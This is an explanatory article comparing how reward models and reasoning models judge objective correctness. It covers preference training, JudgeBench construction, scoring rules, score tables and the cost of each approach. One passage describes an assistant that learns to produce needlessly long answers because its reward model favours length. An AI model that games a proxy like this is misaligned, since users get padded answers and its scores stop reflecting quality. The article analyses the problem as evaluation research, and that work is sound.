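# How well reward models judge factual and programming correctness, compared with reasoning models

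## Reward models, reasoning models and objective correctness

A reward model is a language model retrained to judge how good an answer is. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a rating, usually a single number. Developers of chat assistants use these ratings in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the assistant.

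Both uses depend on the scores being right. "Right" is hard to define for a poem, but a factual question has a correct answer, and a program either does what the task requires or doesn't. Where someone can check the answers, we can measure how often a reward model scores the correct one above the incorrect one. The natural alternative is a reasoning model, a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of working before it answers. It can also judge answers if it is given the question and the candidates and asked which is better.

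### Learning from comparisons

Reward models learn from preference data. Each record holds a prompt and two answers, one labeled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). The labels may come from paid annotators, experts, another language model or an automatic check. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of grades: a rater may be quite sure which of two answers is better without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

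Some annotation schemes also record how much better one response is than the other, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater preferred. This matters for correctness because a slight preference for a neater program is then recorded the same way as a preference for a program that runs over one that crashes.

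To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1. The training loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the rater actually made:

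loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is the sigmoid of 1.5, about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the rater had picked the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been only 0.18, and the loss would be about 1.70. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss over many thousands of records. Each record pushes the gap toward the rater's choice with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so records where the model already favors the rater's choice change the weights little.

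The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same probability and loss. Zhao proves more generally that one can add any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores without changing any predicted preference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 2.0 means that raters would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one to the same question, not that the answer is correct or even decent.

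Even a perfectly trained reward model will score a wrong answer higher if most raters prefer it. Suppose 70 of 100 raters pick answer A over answer B. The average loss over those 100 comparisons is smallest when the sigmoid of the score gap is 0.7, which means A scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B. The gap is the same whether or not A is correct, and more raters like these would only make the estimate of it more precise.

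### Kinds of judge

"Judge" here covers any language model, trained or merely prompted, that picks the better of two answers or rates one of them.

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and no text. Developers build it by adding a small layer to an existing language model, the base model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. The reward model scores each answer separately (pointwise scoring), so comparing two answers means subtracting one score from the other.

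A generative reward model is also trained to judge, but it writes a critique first and derives its score or verdict from that text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset and paper from NVIDIA, covers both designs. The researchers built the scalar version from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, using a scaled form of the loss above. Training a generative version from the same model by reinforcement learning did not work. They succeeded only after switching to a related reasoning model with 49 billion parameters, and concluded that a generative reward model needs a base that can reason before it responds. This is one team's experience, but it shows how little now separates generative reward models from reasoning models. It also means that a comparison of the two designs can easily end up measuring differences between their base models.

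A reasoning model can judge answers without being trained to judge, using a prompt that contains the instructions, the question and the answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the model's final answer against a key or running its code against tests. Reward models are instead trained on someone's choices between pairs of texts. Training for correctness might make reasoning models better judges of it, but they are trained to produce right answers, not to spot errors in other answers, so how well the skill transfers has to be measured.

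The wording of the prompt also matters. Lambert reprints the widely copied judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, which lists accuracy as one of six qualities to consider, alongside others such as relevance, depth and creativity. These instructions allow a model to prefer a livelier answer even if it contains a factual error.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) as synonyms. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward models from LLM-based judges in *JudgeBench*, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right and the other wrong, but they grant that the two are converging. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list GPT-4o with a judging prompt under the same table heading as DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a model trained specifically as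 a judge. Readers therefore need to check whether a claim about "generative reward models" refers to systems with such training. Lambert, for instance, writes that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. This general claim doesn't establish which are better at judging correctness, because RewardBench, long the standard benchmark, covers chat and safety as well as reasoning.

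### Why the preferred answer may be wrong

Objective correctness is correctness that one can check against a known answer, a proof or a program's tests, independently of taste. It differs from preference, since even a careful person can prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

A rater might be asked to compare two answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" One answer is "About 70 °C." The other says that water boils at 100 °C because the boiling point is a fixed property of a pure substance, and that the thin, cold air only makes the kettle take longer to get there. The second answer is false, but it is longer, gives a reason and sounds like a school textbook. A rater who doesn't know the physics and has many other comparisons to get through could quite reasonably mark it as the better one.

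Now take a programming task, to write a function that reports whether a number is prime. One answer simply tries every smaller number as a divisor, which is slow and correct. The other is this:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    """Return True if n is a prime number."""
    if n < 2:
        return False
    # No need to look beyond the square root of n
    for d in range(2, int(n ** 0.5)):
        if n % d == 0:
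            return False
    return True
```

The idea is sound, the comment is accurate, and the function gives the right result for 7, 10, 97 and 100. But Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so the loop never tries the square root itself. As a result, the function reports that 4, 6, 8, 9, 15, 25, 35 and 49 are prime, though it is right about every other number up to 50. An experienced programmer reading quickly may well prefer it to the slower version for its speed and documentation, which would be good reasons if it worked. But it lacks functional correctness, the property of doing what the task requires. People usually establish this by running tests, but a test suite containing only 7, 10, 97 and 100 would miss the error.

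Sometimes neither answer in a comparison is correct. If one answer puts the boiling point of water on Everest at 100 °C and another at 90 °C, both are wrong, but a well-informed rater will choose 90 because it is closer, and the record will show a wrong answer as "chosen". Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is better than the alternative but often not correct. Readers therefore can't treat a set of chosen answers as a set of facts. Lambert adds that models can still learn from such pairs when the labels are good, which seems right, since it is useful to learn which answer is closer to the truth.

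Raters' habits then carry over into the scores. Zhao describes how this could happen with length. Raters prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to use length as a predictor of their preferences, and the assistant trained on its scores produces long answers whether or not they contain anything the reader needs. The raters' choices were sensible, but the problem starts when training rewards a feature that was only correlated with those choices. Tan and colleagues argue that people judge instruction-following and style fairly easily, but that as problems become more complex they may favour whichever answer looks more plausible or is simply longer.

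The Bradley–Terry formula works with any preference labels, so it isn't the cause of these problems. In mathematics, for example, developers can build preference data automatically by pairing a correct solution, as the chosen answer, with an incorrect one, as the rejected answer. The model and the loss stay the same, but the preferred answer in each of those pairs is now the correct one. (Outcome reward models, a less common design, are trained on individual solutions labeled right or wrong instead of on pairs.) So when a reward model ranks a false answer first, its training data is an obvious possible cause.

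### An order of criteria

A benchmark needs a rule for ranking answers that are better in some ways and worse in others. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and consider style only when choosing between answers that pass both checks. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true but should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but at least attempts the question. "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" even if the wrong answer is better written.

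Under this rule, the slow prime-checker ranks above the fast one, and the curt answer about Everest ranks above the fluent one. Which criterion a flaw falls under depends on the prompt. If the task had set a time limit that the slow program exceeded, its slowness would be a failure to follow the instruction, which counts before anything else. For some requests, the middle criterion, correctness, doesn't apply. Lambert contrasts two machine-written poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States, and only the question has a right answer.

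This order of criteria is a reasonable rule for judging questions that have answers, but ordinary preference data need not follow it. A scalar reward model combines everything the raters cared about into one number, so enough extra polish can outweigh an error unless the training labels consistently favored correctness. Pairwise accuracy, the share of correct/incorrect pairs in which a judge prefers the correct answer, measures how well that number still reflects correctness, with 50% expected from random guessing.

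### Why reward models remain in use

Developers often don't use a reward model to judge correctness in training, because answer keys and tests can reward it directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards now handles much of the training in mathematics and programming. But Liu and colleagues point out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, and most of what people ask an assistant for, such as advice, explanations or a tactful email, comes with no rule that a program could apply. Lambert similarly says that preference training mostly shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, while verifiable rewards improve performance where checking is possible.

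A single request can require both correctness and readability. Someone who asks why a function fails, and wants it explained to a beginner, needs a correct diagnosis and a readable explanation, but a test suite can check at most the repaired code. Outside training, there may be no reference answer to check against, as when a user asks about tax law or an unfamiliar error message. A system that samples several answers and keeps the best must then rely on a judge to choose. If that judge is a reward model trained mainly on general preferences, it will be used to assess facts and code whether or not it was trained for that.

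## Reward models and reasoning models compared on the same answer pairs

Comparing reward models with reasoning models requires a set of answers that both have judged and that someone has checked independently. JudgeBench is such a set, but it is small and uses different scoring rules for the two kinds of model, so comparing the published percentages directly can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### From exam questions to answer pairs

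Tan and colleagues began with existing collections of hard questions that have known answers and can be graded automatically. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options per question. LiveBench supplied the reasoning questions, which include logic puzzles, and the competition mathematics questions. The coding tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

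GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest general models, answered each question several times, and the automatic check marked every answer. The researchers threw out the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer. For example, if the right option for a physics question were C, and GPT-4o chose C three times and F twice, they would pair one of the C answers with one of the F answers.

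This filter removes most questions. For the knowledge category, the researchers drew 100 questions from each of 14 disciplines, and GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of the 1,400. They took 11 pairs per discipline from these 347 questions, 154 in total.

The idea behind the filter is that a model that can't reliably solve a question will also have trouble telling its own good answers from its bad ones. Taking both answers from one model also removes some shortcuts a judge could use. The two answers are similar in style, so a judge that favors its own writing has no reason to favor either. They are also about equally long, averaging 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) for correct answers and 561 for incorrect ones, so a preference for long answers doesn't help a judge.

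The automatic check created another possible shortcut because it sometimes rejected a correct answer over a small formatting error. A pair containing such an answer would have been mislabeled, and a judge could have guessed the label from the untidy format. Tan and colleagues therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, extract the solution from each answer and decide whether it was correct regardless of format. They discarded every answer on which the two checks disagreed. They also reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that formatting was the cause.

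The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. For multiple-choice questions, the label depends only on the option chosen, so an answer that reaches the right option through faulty reasoning still counts as the correct one in the pair.

### Two scoring rules

A scalar reward model gets a pair right if it gives the correct answer the higher score. A prompted judge reads both answers together, and many such judges favor the answer in a particular position. Tan and colleagues therefore ask a prompted judge about every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. The judge gets the pair right if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It gets no credit if it picks a different answer each time or declares two ties.

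Testing each pair in both orders is necessary. Mistral-7B, a small model given a bare prompt, chose the first answer in 624 of its 700 verdicts. Testing it in only one order would have measured little except where the correct answers were placed. Under the two-order rule, it scored 7.4%.

But the rule also changes the score expected from guessing. A reward model that assigned scores at random would get half the pairs right. A prompted judge that guessed each verdict independently would score 25%, because it would have to be right in both answer orders. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a bare prompt as no better than random guessing. That would be true of a judge that guessed but picked the same answer in both orders, but 50.9% is about twice the score expected from independent guesses.

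The rule also lowers the scores of prompted judges that can identify some correct answers. If a reward model and a prompted judge both identify the correct answer in 60% of pairs and guess on the rest, the reward model scores 80% (60% plus half of the remaining 40%), while the prompted judge scores 70% (60% plus a quarter of the remainder). Real judges don't fit this pattern exactly, since a plausible error can lead them to choose the wrong answer in both orders, but the example gives an idea of how large the penalty can be.

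Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, built both a scalar reward model and a generative judge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The reward model got 62.3% of the pairs right, and the judge scored 53.4%. The entire nine-point gap came from the scoring rule, which credits the judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders. The judge contradicted itself on 18.9% of the pairs and never declared a tie, so exactly one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs was right. Adding half of the 18.9% to its score gives its average accuracy in a single order, 62.9%, which is close to the reward model's.

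The same doubt applies to the paper's conclusion that reward models are on par with much more powerful language models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged 225 of the 350 pairs correctly, but Claude earned a point only if it gave the same correct verdict with the answers shown in either order. Claude would almost certainly have scored higher than the reward model if both had been measured the same way.

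### Scores by category

Tan and colleagues tested five reward models from 2024 and several reasoning models, and Liu and colleagues added their own eight reward models in July 2025. The reasoning models all got the same instructions, which were to write their own answer to the question, analyze both candidates, and then choose among five verdicts ranging from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. The percentages below are shares of the same pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the category results and can differ from published averages by 0.1.

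| Judge | Kind and year | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Math (56) | Coding (42) | All 350 pairs | Equal average of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward, 2024 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, 2024 | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward, 2024 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
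| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward, 2024 | 56.5 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Reward, 2024 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 58.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Reward, 2025 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Reward, 2025 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Reward, 2025 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
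| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward, 2025 | 70.1 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | Reward, 2025 | 61.0 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Reward, 2025 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 87.5 | 59.5 | 67.7 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, 2025 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Reward, 2025 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
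| o1-mini | Reasoning, 2024 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning, 2024 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning, 2025 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 | 78.7 |
| o3-mini (low) | Reasoning, 2025 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| o3-mini (medium) | Reasoning, 2025 | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning, 2025 | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 86.2 |

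Among the 2024 models, o1-preview got 264 pairs right and the best reward model got 225, even though o1-preview was scored under a harsher rule. Coding accounts for much of the difference. Four of the five reward models got exactly half of the coding pairs right, as expected from random scores, while o1-preview got 36 of 42 right. Several ordinary prompted models also did badly on coding. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26%, the chance level for a prompted judge.

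On the knowledge pairs, the reasoning models did not stand out from the reward models. DeepSeek-R1 judged 91 of the 154 pairs correctly, no more than the weaker of the two 2024 Skywork reward models, and GRM-Gemma-2B, with only two billion parameters, matched o3-mini at its low setting. The scoring rule somewhat understates what the reasoning models knew, but the same rule applied in coding, where they did stand out.

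The three rows for o3-mini show the same model at three levels of effort. At higher levels, it reasons more before giving its verdict. It judged 36 more pairs correctly at high effort than at low effort. Of those, 27 were in reasoning and coding, seven in knowledge and two in mathematics.

Reward models improved in a year. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model judged 218 pairs correctly in 2024 and 275 in 2025, and an experimental version judged 286 correctly. The newer versions used new training data and a base model of the same size and family. In coding, the number of correct pairs rose from 21 to 33, and to 36 in the experimental version.

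### Do reward models trail on average?

Liu and colleagues conclude that their models score lower on average than the best reasoning models, but higher on knowledge. Their best model, the experimental one, averages 83.4% across the four categories, weighted equally, compared with 86.2% for o3-mini (high).

Counting pairs reverses the order. The Skywork model gets 286 of the 350 pairs right (81.7%), and o3-mini (high) gets 283 (80.9%). These counts are calculated from the published category percentages, and the overall percentages follow the method Tan and colleagues use for their own overall scores.

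The ranking reverses because the categories differ in size. The Skywork model wins by 19 pairs in knowledge and one in mathematics, and loses by 11 in reasoning and six in coding, so it finishes three pairs ahead if every pair counts the same. When the categories are averaged equally, a pair in the much smaller coding category has nearly four times the weight of a knowledge pair, so the six-pair loss in coding outweighs the 19-pair win in knowledge.

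Neither average is definitive. The knowledge category has 154 pairs because the researchers took 11 from each of 14 disciplines, and the coding category has 42 because that is how many the process produced. They did not choose these proportions to match what people ask of a judge. Weighting the four categories equally avoids this problem but gives coding, which has the least data, a quarter of the total.

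Both gaps are also small enough that they could be due to chance, so we can't tell from JudgeBench which of these two judges is better overall. The difference between their pair counts is 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 2.9 points if the two judges' errors are independent. On the same assumption, the difference in the equal average is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.7. The unequal scoring rules may also understate o3-mini's accuracy relative to the Skywork model's. Leaving ties aside, if o3-mini contradicted itself on only seven of the 67 pairs it lost, its average accuracy in a single order would be higher than the Skywork model's. If it contradicted itself on all 67, that accuracy would be 90.4%.

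The claim that reward models trail reasoning models holds for most of the 2025 reward models but is doubtful for the strongest. Six of the eight score below o1-preview on both averages. The regular 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores higher than o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on both averages, higher than o3-mini (medium) only when every pair counts the same, and below o3-mini (high) on both.

Labels in published tables can also mislead. In the table by Liu and colleagues, the row labelled "o3-mini", with no effort setting, has o1-mini's category scores from JudgeBench, so its 70.3% average appears to belong to the older model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two kinds of average in one column of a table. It lists the paper's own judge at 82.0%, just above an earlier judge, GRAM-R², at 81.0%, but the first figure is a share of pairs and the second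 is an equal average. GRAM-R² leads by share of pairs, 84.9% to 82.0%, and the newer judge leads by equal average, 85.1% to 81.0%.

### How much 42 coding pairs can show

With 42 coding pairs, each verdict changes a score by 2.4 percentage points, so a few lucky ones can make a noticeable difference. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying accuracies that fit a result reasonably well. For 21 correct out of 42, it runs from about 36% to 64% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples). The 2024 reward models may therefore have been guessing, or may have had a modest ability that this sample was too small to show. For the best Skywork model's 36 out of 42, the interval runs from 72% to 93%. Even a score of 42 out of 42 doesn't prove perfect judgment, because its interval extends down to 92%.

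o3-mini (high) judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, so it was right on every pair that another judge missed. The four reward models at 50% each missed 21 pairs. If two judges were equally good, 21 disagreements would all favor the same judge less than once in a million tries. The best Skywork model missed six pairs, and six disagreements between equally good judges would all favor the same one about 3% of the time. For problems of this kind, o3-mini's advantage over the 2024 reward models is therefore beyond reasonable doubt. Its advantage over the 2025 model is likely, but a slightly different set of 42 problems might have erased it.

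Four identical scores of 50% are unlikely to come from independent guessing, since a judge that guesses gets exactly 21 out of 42 right only about 12% of the time. Two of the four models come from Skywork and the other two are different sizes of InternLM's reward model, so models from the same developer may have failed on many of the same problems. The five overall scores fall between 59% and 64%, and Tan and colleagues say a likely reason is that reward models of the time were trained on similar public preference data.

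Scores in the larger categories are steadier but still vary. To find out whether 154 knowledge pairs were enough, Tan and colleagues increased them to 770 and ran six prompted models again. The ranking stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to about four points. GPT-4o fell from 50.7% to 46.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 35.1% to 39.4%. A two-point lead in the knowledge column is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, but chance is a less likely explanation for the best Skywork model's 12-point lead over o3-mini (high).

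### The effect of GPT-4o writing the answers

GPT-4o's own mistakes determined which questions stayed in the set, so the set should be unusually hard for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues measured this bias by repeating the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers. This produced 270 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 51 on reasoning, 34 on mathematics and 31 on coding.

Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was the better judge depended on which of them had written the answer pairs. On GPT-4o's pairs, Claude scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. On Claude's pairs, Claude scored 44.8% and GPT-4o scored 53.9%.

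GPT-4o did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, the opposite of what the bias alone would produce. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that Claude, as the stronger reasoner, makes errors that are harder to spot. Part of the drop comes from the mix of questions, since knowledge questions, on which GPT-4o does poorly, make up 57% of Claude's pairs and only 44% of GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o had kept the same accuracy in each category, this difference alone would have lowered its score from 56.6% to about 55.4%, a little under half of the drop. The same calculation explains only half a point of Claude's fall of almost 20 points, so Claude does have difficulty judging its own answers.

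This is less of a problem for comparing reward models with reasoning models, because none of the judges in the table wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues found that the differences in score between judges other than the two writers were similar on both sets. o1-preview and o3-mini may be exceptions, because OpenAI made them as well as GPT-4o. If they make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o, the set is a little harder for them than for DeepSeek-R1 or a reward model built on Llama, and their scores are too low.

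### Scores from 2026

All the models in the table are now old. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones as part of a study of why judges disagree. The researchers gave 21 language models answer pairs from 17 public sources, including JudgeBench, and reported accuracy on a quarter of each source set aside for testing. On the JudgeBench portion, Kimi-K3 scored 93.5%, Qwen3.6-27B 90.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 71.4%. These scores appear to be for the models' own verdicts, before the researchers applied their method for adapting a judge to a given standard.

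The three percentages come from a quarter of a small benchmark, so the sample is very small. They fit 72, 70 and 55 correct verdicts out of 77 pairs, or the same proportions of a multiple of 77. With 77 pairs, the 95% interval for Kimi-K3 would run from 86% to 97%. It is also uncertain whether each judge wrote out its working before deciding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly below the 73.1% of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, which would be surprising if V4-Pro had reasoned at length about every pair. The three figures may therefore not all be scores for reasoning.

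A judge may choose a false answer because it misses the error, or because it detects the error but gives more weight to the answer's clarity or detail. Cao and colleagues had judges compare answers on 87 separate qualities as well as overall. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of these 87 comparisons. But they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct, and 64.2% on which response was more factually accurate. These figures cover all 17 sources, not just JudgeBench. They suggest that judges who disagree about a winner often disagree about which answer is right, not only about how much correctness should count.

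Scalar reward models have not produced a comparable jump. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compared judges and listed Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 80.0%, its equally weighted average from the year before. The paper's own system has a language model look up suitable criteria and run checks, such as executing code, before it decides. It reached 82.1% and 85.2% with two Qwen3.5 models, a modest lead over the Skywork model, but it is closer to a prompted judge with tools than to a scalar reward model.

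Scores from different papers can't always be compared. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained to reason, scores 56.1% in Chen and colleagues' paper and 78.8% in Wang and colleagues' paper. That gap of almost 23 points is larger than the gap between the best 2024 reward model and o3-mini (high), so the two papers must have run the judge or scored it differently. Wang and colleagues also list "DeepSeek-R1-0528", the name of a later release, with the same four category scores that the original DeepSeek-R1 received in JudgeBench. The size of the benchmark varies too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as the 350 pairs by GPT-4o plus the 270 by Claude, and a percentage of all 620 is not comparable with a percentage of the 350 GPT-4o pairs.

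JudgeBench still separates strong judges from weak ones, since Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 22 points apart. It probably also separates the best general models of 2026 from the best scalar reward model of 2025. Kimi-K3 leads the experimental Skywork model by 10 to 12 points, depending on the averaging method, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that lead even with 77 pairs. But the lead is weak evidence about scalar scoring as a method, because the Skywork model is more than a year older and has only 8 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Qwen3.6-27B. A fair test would need a 2026 scalar reward model, trained from a similarly strong base and scored on the same pairs.

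JudgeBench can barely separate the leading judges. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.6-27B may be only two pairs apart. Scores may also be high because the models have seen the material before. Tan and colleagues suspected this of RewardBench, where the best models had reached 97% on the mathematics and code pairs, and they offered JudgeBench as a harder alternative. JudgeBench's pairs have been public since 2024, and its source questions for longer. A judge's accuracy on these pairs closely follows its ability to solve the questions itself, so a model that has memorized the solutions could score well without being better at finding errors in new answers.

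## How a single score and a reasoned verdict are produced

A scalar reward model scores an answer without generating any text. A reasoning judge can first solve the problem, then check each answer against its own solution. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a school algebra problem.

Two chatbots are told that the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 and are asked to find a point that must lie on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is therefore (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Both answers reach f(8) = 2, and Answer B continues correctly to 10. Answer A instead halves the original x-coordinate, gets (2, 2) and reports 4.

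### One answer pair, two judges

A scalar model processes the question and answer A as one text, cut into tokens. It keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer, drawing each time on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, it takes the vector h of the final token and computes the score:

r = w · h

The model multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from w and adds the results to get r. It does the same for the question and answer B, and the answer with the higher r wins.

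To rank B first, the model needs a final vector for A that reflects the contradiction between f(8) = 2 in one line and (2, 2) in the next. It has a fixed number of layers in which to find that contradiction, and it can't write "so x must be 8" and build on that line. It can use some intermediate results, because it computes vectors for the working that answer A contains. This should help most when an error is visible in the text, as it is here, and less with a program, where finding the error may require working out what the code does with a particular input.

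A reasoning judge receives the question and both answers, then writes its judgment one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the judge can carry out a longer chain of steps by writing more. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the judges they trained learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer, re-check the candidate answers and compare them. The judge that Sun and colleagues trained similarly worked out that the sum in the algebra problem was 10, found the mistake in A's second step and chose B.

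But a judge that can work through a problem won't necessarily do so. Sun and colleagues built their judge from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. Before the extra training, this model solved the algebra problem correctly when asked to, but when asked to compare the two answers, it approved A's steps, faulted B for deriving (8, 2) and chose A.

Written reasoning also takes more computation. The amount of arithmetic is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens it processes. Suppose the question has 200 tokens and each answer has 560, about the average in JudgeBench. A scalar model processes 1,520 tokens, because it needs the question twice. A judge that is given both answers together processes 1,320 tokens and then writes its reasoning. For most of the smaller judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained, the reasoning settled at around 500 tokens,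 for a total of 1,820. That is only a fifth more arithmetic for a model of the same size, but the judge must write those 500 tokens one after another, while a scalar model can process all of its tokens in parallel. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the judge would need about four times as much arithmetic as the scalar model.

The difference grows with the number of candidates. A scalar model needs 32 scores to rank 32 answers. A judge that compares two answers at a time needs 31 comparisons to find a winner by knockout and 496 to compare every pair, and it writes out its reasoning for each one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built the generative reward model DeepSeek-GRM, concede in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that generative reward models are much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning.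 They add that a system can sample several judgments in parallel, which uses more computing power but adds little waiting time.

### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

Tan and colleagues tested whether judging is easier than solving, since a judge only has to recognize a correct answer that is already there. They had four general models from 2024 solve the JudgeBench questions and compared the results with the same models' verdicts on the answer pairs. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, it solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. The table gives the results for all four models as numbers of items, calculated from the published percentages.

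| Model | Coding: solved (of 42) | Coding: judged correctly | Math: solved (of 56) | Math: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 27 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 28 | 21 | 38 | 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 11 | 21 | 36 |

The published table appears to have swapped Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics, because the percentages match whole numbers of questions only if the two scores are switched. The table above uses the corrected order. With this correction, Llama judges only one more mathematics question correctly than it solves, instead of about four, so Tan and colleagues' claim that judges do significantly better than solvers in mathematics rests mainly on GPT-4o and Gemini. The coding result is more consistent, because every model solved at least six more problems than it judged correctly.

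The two-order scoring rule accounts for only some of the shortfall in coding, since the same rule applied in mathematics, where none of the four models did worse at judging than at solving. Tan and colleagues conclude that programs are harder to evaluate and that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot.

A likely reason is that a judge can use its own solution more easily in mathematics than in programming. If it works out that the answer is 10, it can reject an answer of 4 without finding the mistake. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so a judge that has written a working program still has to trace each candidate through possible inputs to find which one fails. For knowledge questions with lettered options, the judge again only has to compare final answers, and GPT-4o scored similarly at solving and judging these questions (48.7% and 50.6%).

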